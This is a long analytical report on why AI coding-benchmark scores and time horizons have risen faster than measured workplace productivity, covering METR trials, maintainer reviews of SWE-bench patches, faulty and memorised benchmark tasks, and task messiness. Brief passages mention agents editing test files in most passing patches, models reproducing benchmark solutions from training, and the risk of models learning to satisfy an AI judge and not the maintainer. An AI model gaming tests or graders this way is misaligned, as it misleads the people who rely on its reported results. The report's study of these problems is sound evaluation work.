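# Why AI Benchmark Gains Outpace Measured Productivity Gains

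## The gap and the explanations offered for it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Benchmark scores have risen steeply for several years, especially in software engineering, where a program can often grade an answer by running tests on the code. Researchers who study people using the same models at work have found much smaller productivity gains, and in one well-known case a loss. The reason for this gap matters because many forecasts of AI's effects start from benchmark trends. The predicted effects will arrive late if benchmarks overstate every model's ability by the same amount. If the overstatement grows with each new model, the forecasts also overestimate the speed of progress.

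In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Most of the researchers worked at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But when METR ran a randomised trial, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, mainly that model and its predecessor, even though its horizon had made a large speedup on hour-long tasks seem likely.

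### Where both sides stand in late 2026

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since reached a time horizon of roughly one human work week, and that time horizons now double every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is nearly fifty times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was under an hour.

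The exact time horizon is uncertain because few of METR's original tasks were long enough to challenge recent models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, although Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on such tasks and models a year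 earlier were clearly below it.

Results on real work have also improved, but by less. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform inside the company's research teams. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports from that study that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026), at the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

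Those success rates on real work do not measure time saved. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) did measure time, on a task where participants tried to make a training script run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people using Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 45% reduction in completion time. The pilot compared two models and had no group working unaided, and success could be measured by timing the script. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study which found that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two. Gains of this size are large by the standards of most workplace technology but small compared with a fiftyfold rise in the time horizon.

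### Why a pass rate is not a time saving

A benchmark score is normally a pass rate, the share of tasks a model gets right. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk by a METR researcher on reconciling the two kinds of evidence, used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to show how little such a number conveys. Guessing earns 25% and an expert about 75%, so a model with 50% sits halfway between them, and it remains unclear what anyone could use it for. The time horizon was METR's attempt at a more readable scale. Researchers time skilled people on each task, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve for the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

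p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). With a β of 0.6, the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 is close to this, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour.

The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, but people often misread it as the time a model spends working. When models succeed, they usually finish much faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

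In a productivity trial, researchers compare how long people take to complete tasks with and without access to AI, including the time spent writing instructions, waiting, reading and repairing the output, and starting again by hand when it is unusable. The change in completion time is only loosely tied to the model's pass rate. Suppose instructing the model and checking its answer take a fraction *c* of the time the task would take by hand, the model succeeds with probability *p*, and after a failure the developer does the whole task unaided. The expected time is then c + (1 − p) of the original, and the change in completion time is c − p. At a pass rate of 50%, a developer who spends 30% of the original time on instructing and checking finishes 20% sooner on average, while one who spends 60% takes 10% longer. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the developer notices every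 failure.

For this reason, a main contributor to the time-horizon paper wrote in a later METR note that turning a horizon into a speed-up requires screen recordings or tool logs showing how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves. According to the same note, doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a model that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, making each intervention take longer. Becker conjectures that developers may be able to skip careful checking only when a model is right 95 to 99% of the time. If so, *c* stays high over most of the range in which pass rates improve and drops near the top, so years of benchmark progress could save little time before savings grow quickly.

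### Level gaps and trend gaps

A *level gap* is a difference, at one moment, between what a benchmark score suggests and what people see at work. A *trend gap* is a level gap that widens over time, so the benchmark overstates the rate of progress as well as the current state. The two affect forecasts very differently.

The first case is a pure level gap, in which horizons on real work are always a tenth of benchmark horizons. Real work reaches today's benchmark figure once benchmark horizons have grown tenfold, which takes log2(10), or 3.32, doublings. The lag is about 23 months at seven months per doubling and about 12 months at the current 3.6. Both horizons grow at the same rate, so on a logarithmic chart they form parallel lines, with real work shifted to the right. A constant tenfold gap would have put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon on real work at five minutes in early 2025, which makes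 a slowdown on much longer tasks unsurprising. It would put GPT-6 Astra's at four hours. OpenAI's 46% success on tasks of two to four hours is roughly consistent with that, though OpenAI's tasks and its standard of success differ from METR's.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. It found similar exponential growth across domains, even though their levels were very different. Horizons for visual computer use, for example, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. At seven months per doubling, a 100-fold gap is a delay of nearly four years, even if both domains improve at the same rate.

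With a trend gap, the discount grows over time. If the discount doubled every 12 months while benchmark horizons doubled every 3.6 months, horizons on real work would double about every 5.1 months (1/3.6 − 1/12 ≈ 1/5.1), and the lag would lengthen indefinitely.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that this is happening. Using an 80% success rate, Naam compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google found on internal work with METR-style horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index. For matched models, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. On its own, a ratio of 33 would be a level gap, equivalent to 18 months of progress at the current pace. Naam's stronger claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolated one between June and October 2026. Slower growth would be evidence of a trend gap, but the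 data are limited. Four months is only about one doubling, and the benchmark horizons are estimated from index scores, not measured directly on METR's tasks. As models improve, researchers may also give them harder work, which would hold down the measured success rate even as ability rose.

Naam's argument takes the benchmark trend as given, but that trend is uncertain, more in its level than in its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic timing error as large as the spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if more skilled people timed the harder tasks, but this has not been tested. METR's own review of its modelling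 found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%.

Fithian (2026) raises a different objection in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Across 228 tasks, difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. This made some of the earlier growth easier to achieve, but the best models passed the flat range in 2025, so it cannot explain a gap that has opened since.

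### Nine explanations and what each predicts

In the talk, Becker supposed that both results are right and asked what would have to differ between a benchmark and a working day. Several of the explanations below appear in the talk, and others concern how people's work changes once they have the tools. They could all be true, so it is useful to ask what observation would count against each one.

Benchmark tasks are self-contained. The people who time them for METR start without prior knowledge of the task, much as a new hire or freelancer would, whereas a maintainer (a developer who looks after a software project) often knows the solution already and only has to type it. Both Becker and METR stress this difference. Becker adds that context is lost when work changes hands, so delegating the first half of a job may save no time if the person doing the second half needs to know how the first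 was done. If this explanation is right, newcomers to a project should save more time with AI than its long-standing contributors do on similar tasks. If experts are faster than newcomers by a steady factor, the gap stays constant. At the current pace of AI progress, a factor of five amounts to a lag of about eight months.

Real work is also messier, with unclear goals, other people to coordinate with, and no automatic check at the end. If messiness contributes to the gap, success rates should fall as messiness rises among tasks of equal length. Determining whether progress is also slower on messy tasks requires measuring their doubling time separately. It may be longer, because METR points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, and AI companies train heavily on such tasks. Progress may therefore be fastest on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks can measure.

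A closely related problem is implicit requirements, the standards of style, testing and documentation that work must meet even though the task doesn't state them. Automatic grading misses many of them. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) call this substitution of a proxy for the real goal "proxy displacement". They list it among three recurring failures in 28 cases of AI in use and argue that optimising for the proxy makes it worse. If they are right about software, maintainers should reject a sizeable share of the code that passes its tests. There would be a trend gap if that share grew with each generation of models, and at most a level gap if it stayed stable or fell.

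Users may need time to learn how to use AI tools. If so, a person's time savings should grow with practice even when the model and tools stay the same. If savings stayed flat among people with plenty of practice, that would be evidence against this explanation. Becker was sceptical that learning explained the early-2025 result but did not rule it out. A learning curve produces a temporary gap in level, unless new tools keep arriving quickly enough to make old habits useless.

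The tools used in the 2025 trial may have been immature. METR puts much effort and computing power into the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and repeated attempts, and Becker suspects that the trial's code editor got less out of the same models. If so, improving the scaffold should save more time even if the model stays the same. As everyday tools catch up with laboratory ones, time savings at work would for a while grow faster than benchmark scores, the reverse of a trend gap.

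A selection effect arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those it is meant to represent. The developers in METR's trial worked on unusually large, old projects that they knew very well, while Becker thought AI had helped with his own work on smaller ones. If selection accounts for the gap, studies should find larger time savings when they include more typical developers or the tasks that participants prefer to keep out of a trial. The benchmark trend would stay the same. But selection can also make productivity gains seem to grow more slowly than they do. If the people who gain most from AI become less willing to work without it, each new trial will understate the gain by more than the one before.

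People may also mostly delegate work that older models could already do. Someone who asks only for small edits gains little from a model that can work for a week. If so, switching typical users between a stronger and a weaker model would barely change their output, and any effect would be concentrated among those who delegate long or difficult tasks. Ability would then have grown as fast as the benchmarks indicate, and productivity would follow when people changed what they delegate.

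Task substitution is the shift of working time towards tasks that AI has made faster, including some that were not worth doing before. For example, a developer might use AI to build a chart in ten minutes that would have taken three hours without it, and that they would not otherwise have built. The time saved on that task is large, but the value gain, the increase in useful work, is small. Time savings on the tasks people choose to do with AI should therefore exceed their value gain, and the difference should shrink when researchers fix the list of tasks in advance. Time saved can thus overstate what AI's ability is worth, though this does not imply that benchmarks overstate how much that ability has grown.

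Finally, the bottleneck may lie elsewhere, in review, meetings, decisions or waiting for other teams. Suppose writing code takes 30% of a project's time. Halving that part shortens the project by 15%, halving it again saves another 7.5%, and eliminating it would save 30% in total. If this explanation is right, code production should rise much more than the number of finished products, and queues should form at the stages AI has not sped up. Benchmarks could then accurately measure the pace of progress in coding, but each doubling of coding speed would still bring a smaller gain in output than the last until the other stages changed as well.

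## The same code judged by tests and by maintainers

The implicit-requirements explanation depends on what share of test-passing code maintainers reject and whether that share grows with newer models. Researchers can check both with SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, because its tasks come from open-source projects whose maintainers can review the same code the benchmark has graded.

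### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests) in 12 open-source Python projects. For each issue, the project had already merged a pull request containing a fix and tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests for every task. Tests in the first set fail before the fix and pass after it, so they show whether the issue is resolved. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and they catch damage to other parts of the project.

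A coding agent, a model working inside a scaffold, receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project from before the repair. It edits files without seeing the tests, producing a set of code changes called a patch. According to *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026), the grading program adds the tests only after the agent has finished. It then runs both sets of tests, and the patch passes only if every test passes.

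Nobody reads the code, so a patch can be hard to follow, ignore the project's conventions or leave the documentation out of date and still get full marks. The agent's own tests don't affect the score either, because the grading program resets the test files. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) found that 81.5% of passing patches from 18 recent models edited a test file.

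SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI chose after 93 software developers had checked 1,699 tasks for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers checked each task, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it. Most of the 500 are short. The developers estimated that 196 would take under 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

### Eighteen issues and the cost of repair

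In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared the two standards on 18 issues from its developer trial. Fifteen came from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a Python testing library. Maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours per issue, averaging 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues in a basic scaffold, and METR ran the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions. The model passed 38% of the time, give or take 19 percentage points.

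METR's researchers then read 15 of the pull requests and judged that all of them, including the four that had passed the tests, needed substantial extra work before a maintainer could merge them.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
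| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Problems other than failures of core functionality were about as common in patches that passed the tests as in those that failed. Passing therefore predicted little about the rest of the work, although four patches are far too few to be sure. A model with a time horizon of about an hour should succeed a little less than half the time on tasks averaging 1.3 hours, and this one succeeded 38% of the time under automatic grading. The issues were therefore no harder than ordinary benchmark tasks, and the success rate fell to zero because the standard changed.

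Unmergeable code can still save time if it is quick to repair. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of these pull requests mergeable, while the original maintainer took 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes, to do the whole job. Let *o* be the minutes a developer spends on writing instructions, waiting and reviewing. Delegating the issue and repairing the result takes *o* + 42 minutes, so the change in completion time is

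(o + 42) / 78 − 1

Delegation breaks even when *o* is 36 minutes. A developer who spends 15 minutes on those steps finishes 27% sooner, and one who spends 50 takes 18% longer. The 19% slowdown measured in METR's trial would require about 51 minutes. On these figures, unmergeable code greatly reduces the time a developer can spend on the other steps before delegation becomes slower, but it does not cause a slowdown by itself.

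Repair time also differed between attempts that passed the tests and those that failed. The passing attempts needed 26 minutes of repair, which leaves 52 minutes for the other steps. The average implies that the eleven failing attempts needed about 48 minutes, which leaves 30. A developer doesn't know in advance which kind of attempt they will get.

METR describes the repair times as very rough and subjective. Its researchers estimated them by comparing each attempt with the human solution, and someone without that solution would need extra time to find out what was wrong. But a developer might spend less time than estimated by throwing away a hopeless attempt, or by telling the agent that it forgot the documentation and letting it try again. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, so an agent's work on a small internal tool might need much less repair.

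### What maintainers accepted

METR published a larger study in March 2026, this time with maintainers as reviewers. It recruited two maintainers from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one from pytest, which runs tests. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

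The main analysis uses 265 patches that passed the tests. METR assumed that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed them, and a small check of 27 issues supported this assumption. Maintainers found only one issue where an acceptable patch had failed the tests.

Reviewers worked in GitHub on private copies of the projects. They knew that some pull requests came from people, but not which ones. METR asked them to decide as they would in real life, but without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had prompted the agents to write proper ones, and it deleted leftover debugging files. Overlooking the tests and deleting the files both favoured the models.

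Reviewers disagree, and a maintainer might refuse a good patch over taste. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, although they rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR then divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%.

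On average, the adjusted score was 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. METR's standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline, which is considerable with only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. Over that range, the adjusted gap runs from about 16 to 30 points, so there is little doubt that it exists.

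Implicit requirements explain only some of the rejections. Maintainers gave a main reason for each one. Some rejections were for poor quality, such as verbose code or disregard for the project's standards, but others were for code that broke something else or didn't resolve the issue. Breaking other code and failing to resolve the issue are ordinary errors that better tests would have caught.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its patches that had passed the tests. The number of accepted patches hardly rose with Opus 4, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on quality. Most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement over Opus 4 was in quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models, so a good test score did not guarantee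 tidy code. Still, the progress between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 suggests that models can learn maintainers' quality standards too.

METR warned against treating the result as a limit on what the models could do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a pull request after a first review. METR had also made little effort to get the best out of each model, and better prompting would probably remove many of the quality problems. It still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. These caveats weaken claims about ability more than the link to productivity, because someone has to read the first attempt and explain what is wrong with it before the agent can make a second. The study did not measure how long an agent and a reviewer together take to finish a patch.

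### Whether the gap is widening

METR also fitted a straight line to each set of scores against the models' release dates. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. The two trends may therefore differ, but the estimated difference varied widely between versions of the analysis.

| Data used | Maintainers' scores rose more slowly by (points a year) | Standard error |
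|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted for the human baseline | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Leading models only, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| All five models, unadjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only, adjusted | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |

The 95% confidence interval for the main estimate runs from about −1 to 20 points a year. Restricting the sample to models that led the field at release removes only GPT-5, but it cuts the estimate by more than half and widens the interval to about −20 to 28. Much of the apparent trend therefore came from one model with weak code quality. The results also vary by project. The gap narrowed on scikit-learn, the only project with two reviewers. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so their results may partly reflect one person's standards.

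The unadjusted figure is larger because the adjustment divides the maintainers' line by 68%, making it about one and a half times as steep. The test line stays the same because every human patch passes the tests. The two published differences imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and maintainers' acceptance by 12.5, or 18.4 after adjustment.

A more basic problem with measuring the trend in percentage points is that the gap between test scores and accepted work can grow even when reviewers are no more likely to reject a passing patch. Suppose maintainers always accept the same share *f* of the patches that pass the tests. If test scores rise by *g* points a year, accepted work rises by *f* × *g*, and the gap grows by (1 − *f*) × *g*. In METR's adjusted averages, *f* is about 0.58. With *g* at 28, the gap should grow by nearly 12 points a year, slightly more than the 9.6 that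 METR observed. The data therefore fit a constant rejection rate at least as well as a rising one.

A constant share produces only a level gap in time horizons. If success on the tests follows the usual curve, with horizon *h* and slope β, and maintainers accept a share *f* of passing work whatever the length of the task, half of all attempts are acceptable at a task length of

h × (2f − 1)^(1/β)

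With *f* at 0.58 and β at 1, this is 0.16 × *h*, or about a sixth of the test horizon for every model, so both horizons double at the same rate. The fraction is very sensitive to *f*, falling to a tenth at an acceptance share of 0.55 and rising to three tenths at 0.65.

That sensitivity may partly explain why METR's horizon estimates vary so much. The test horizon was about twice the maintainer horizon for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nine times for Opus 4 and 20 times for GPT-5. For Sonnet 4.5, the newest model, METR estimated 50 minutes by the tests and 8 by the maintainers, and put the overstatement at roughly sevenfold. The benchmark also contains few long tasks, so the curves extend well beyond the data. METR drew no conclusion about the trend because its confidence interval for the difference in doubling times was so wide, from −158 months to 2. If the sevenfold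 gap were constant, it would equal 2.8 doublings, a delay of about 20 months at the pace of early 2025 and about ten at the current pace.

### Faults in the tests themselves

Tests can also fail good code, which makes models look less able than they are. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, despite the 2024 screening.

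The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. In one task, about diagrams made by the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the task description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug in a function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed because of the other two.

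This matters for METR's result because METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable. OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Suppose the three projects in METR's study had the same proportion of faulty tasks, and every model had in fact solved all of them correctly. If maintainers accepted these solutions at the usual adjusted rate, the models' scores under maintainer review would rise by roughly nine or ten points. That would still leave a gap of about 15 points, and METR's check of 27 issues suggests that the true correction is smaller.

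Another problem is that the issues and their solutions are public, so models may have seen them in training, which would raise their scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and for some tasks each model reproduced the original solution or details of the description word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning included information about the parameter from a later release.

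With 82 faulty tasks, a model with no such knowledge should score at most about 84%. Goel and colleagues ran 18 models, and the best scored 89.4%. Lucky guesses at names and hidden requirements may explain part of the excess, and memory is an obvious candidate for the rest. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it in training, and stopped reporting scores. If OpenAI is right, this is a trend gap, because newer models score higher without being correspondingly better at the work. The distortion is probably greatest near the ceiling, where few sound tasks are left to solve. Leading scores had risen by only six points in the six months before OpenAI's decision.

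OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, as a replacement. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. Reviewers assisted by AI agents judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and a separate group of software engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%.

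Some of those tasks had overly strict tests or vague or misleading descriptions, which tend to lower scores. Others had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work could pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. If 30% of tasks are broken and a model passes 80.3% of all tasks, at least a tenth of the benchmark's tasks are broken ones that the model passed. Anyone using the steep rise in scores to measure progress would need to know how many of the passes on broken tasks reflect complete solutions, which the pass rate alone doesn't show.

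### Newer models and stricter grading

METR's study stops at Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The closest later test is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by more than 20 open-source developers for projects they maintain. For each task, the maintainer listed the conditions a pull request must meet. Some are blockers, and a patch that misses one scores zero. The others, such as readability and style, add to the score of a patch that meets every blocker.

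Several of the checks cover things SWE-bench doesn't measure. One runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail if they test anything relevant. Others limit how many files or lines a patch may change, and a language model reviews the quality of the code. One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every existing warning in a C++ project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. The output is identical today, but if someone later changed where the function sends its messages, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer had specified that this flaw should block the patch from being merged.

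In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best FrontierCode scores, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The difference between these and SWE-bench scores of 80% or more can't be attributed to maintainers' standards alone, because the tasks are different and Cognition wanted difficult ones. Isolating the effect of those standards requires comparing test results and maintainers' conditions on the same patches, as METR's study did. FrontierCode also gives agents written guidelines on testing and style, which makes some implicit requirements explicit.

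Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, an article about Cognition's use of its models, says the newer Claude Fable 5 "clears Cognition's own bar". Both companies have a commercial interest in that claim. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's leaderboard has already moved to version 2.0, so scores from different dates may not be comparable. METR suggested in 2025 that the gap might close if language models could judge quality well enough to provide a training signal. FrontierCode relies partly on such judges, which makes this more plausible, but training on their scores could also teach models to satisfy the judge instead of the maintainer.

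Models seem to have caught up on one implicit requirement, testing. All four passing patches in METR's 2025 review lacked adequate tests. Goel and colleagues put small artificial bugs into code from 271 newer solutions and ran the agents' tests on it. Those tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) used four methods to compare Claude's tests with two collections of human-written tests, and found them broadly comparable on all four.

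The evidence on unnecessary code is more mixed. Goel and colleagues removed each block of a patch in turn and reran the benchmark's tests, counting a block as needed if a test failed. By this measure, 88.7% of the agents' code was needed on SWE-bench Verified, against 86.4% of the developers'. A stricter check, which also compared how the code behaved on other inputs, put the developers 4.5 points ahead. Models with higher pass rates did not write leaner code, so a higher pass rate doesn't mean reviewers will have less unnecessary code to read. The correlation between pass rate and the share of code that was needed was close to zero on SWE-bench Verified. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks, it was −0.59, so higher-scoring models tended to leave more code that the tests didn't need.

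How far a score falls under human review also depends on what the reviewer judges. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, an expert found 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete, a much lower rejection rate than METR's maintainers had. The expert judged whether the patch met the security requirement, whereas a maintainer must also be willing to look after the code for years. Maintainers of live projects apply that fuller standard when they decide what to merge, and *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found no rise in merge rates on public GitHub when developers switched to higher-scoring models.

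## How performance changes with messier tasks and more context

People who say that real work is harder than a benchmark often confuse missing context with messiness. A task lacks context when its description leaves out something an experienced insider would know, such as where similar bugs have appeared before or whether the organisation prefers a quick patch to a thorough repair. A task is messy when its goal, feedback or surroundings are hard to work with even for someone who has that context.

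*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, describes one task that depends on context and another that is messy. The first was a tidy request from METR's own software work to add simple comments to ten Python files. A developer who maintained the code needed only about five minutes, but three AI models never completed it in about 30 attempts. In the second, the model has to work out a hidden function, and every probe carries a penalty. Inside knowledge wouldn't help, but there is no easy way to check a guess, and the task was one of the hardest of its length for models.

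An employer can often supply missing context by giving an agent access to old discussions and documents, but messiness is usually part of the work and needs a different remedy.

### Sixteen ways for a task to be messy

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 yes-or-no properties that they expected to be common in real work and hard for models. Examples include whether the situation changes while the model is working, whether an early mistake does permanent damage, whether the model has to guess how someone will judge its work, and whether a result could meet every stated condition but be useless for its purpose. Two contractors and a METR researcher checked for these properties in the tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench, which supply the paper's longer tasks. A task's messiness score is the number of properties it has.

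Longer tasks tended to be messier, so the researchers first predicted each task's success rate from its length and then compared the prediction with the result. Each extra property lowered success by about 8 percentage points. Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length had left unexplained. (The graph of this result plots a plain difference between the two rates. Elsewhere the paper defines the shortfall as a proportion of the predicted rate, which would make the effect smaller.)

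The drop is easier to compare with other gaps as a change in task length. On the curve used for time horizons, near a 50% success rate, a loss of 0.081 in success has the same effect as multiplying the length of the task by

e^(4 × 0.081 / β)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies a β of about 1. At that β, each property has the same effect as making the task 1.4 times longer. At a β of 0.6, which is close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, the factor is 1.7.

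METR's tasks were fairly tidy. They averaged 3.2 of 16 messiness properties and none scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Going from 3.2 to 9 would divide the time horizon by 6.5 to 23, depending on β. If that factor stayed constant, AI would reach a given time horizon on the messier tasks about 10 to 16 months later, at the current pace of progress. This estimate is rough at best, because it extrapolates beyond every task that METR rated and assumes that all 16 properties have the same effect.

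### Whether progress is slower on messy tasks

On tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and early 2025, in both the messier and the tidier half of the collection. Because the messier half started lower, this equal gain in points implies faster growth in its time horizon. A rise from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by nine, while a rise from 40% to 80% multiplies them by six. With a β of 1, the horizons grow by the same factors. Within the range METR tested, models did worse on messier tasks but showed no visible sign of improving more slowly on them.

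The main weakness of this evidence is the narrow range of messiness scores. A program could score all of the tasks, and none involved working with or against other autonomous agents, so both halves lacked two of the most ordinary features of office work. Progress could be equally fast at messiness scores of 2 and 6 but much slower at 12. Kwa and colleagues also chose the messiness properties partly because the models of the time struggled with them, and they warn that the ratings may predict performance less well for models released much earlier or later.

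They also tried making one task messier. The original task was to find a fact in "the AR report", which was somewhere in a set of folders. The new version didn't name the report, its folders were named with random numbers, and its files had names like "final". People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. When given the report's name, o1 often searched for those exact words, found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. What makes a task messy for a person can be harmless or even helpful to a model. Because o1 succeeded more often on a task that now took people longer, this change would have raised its measured time horizon.

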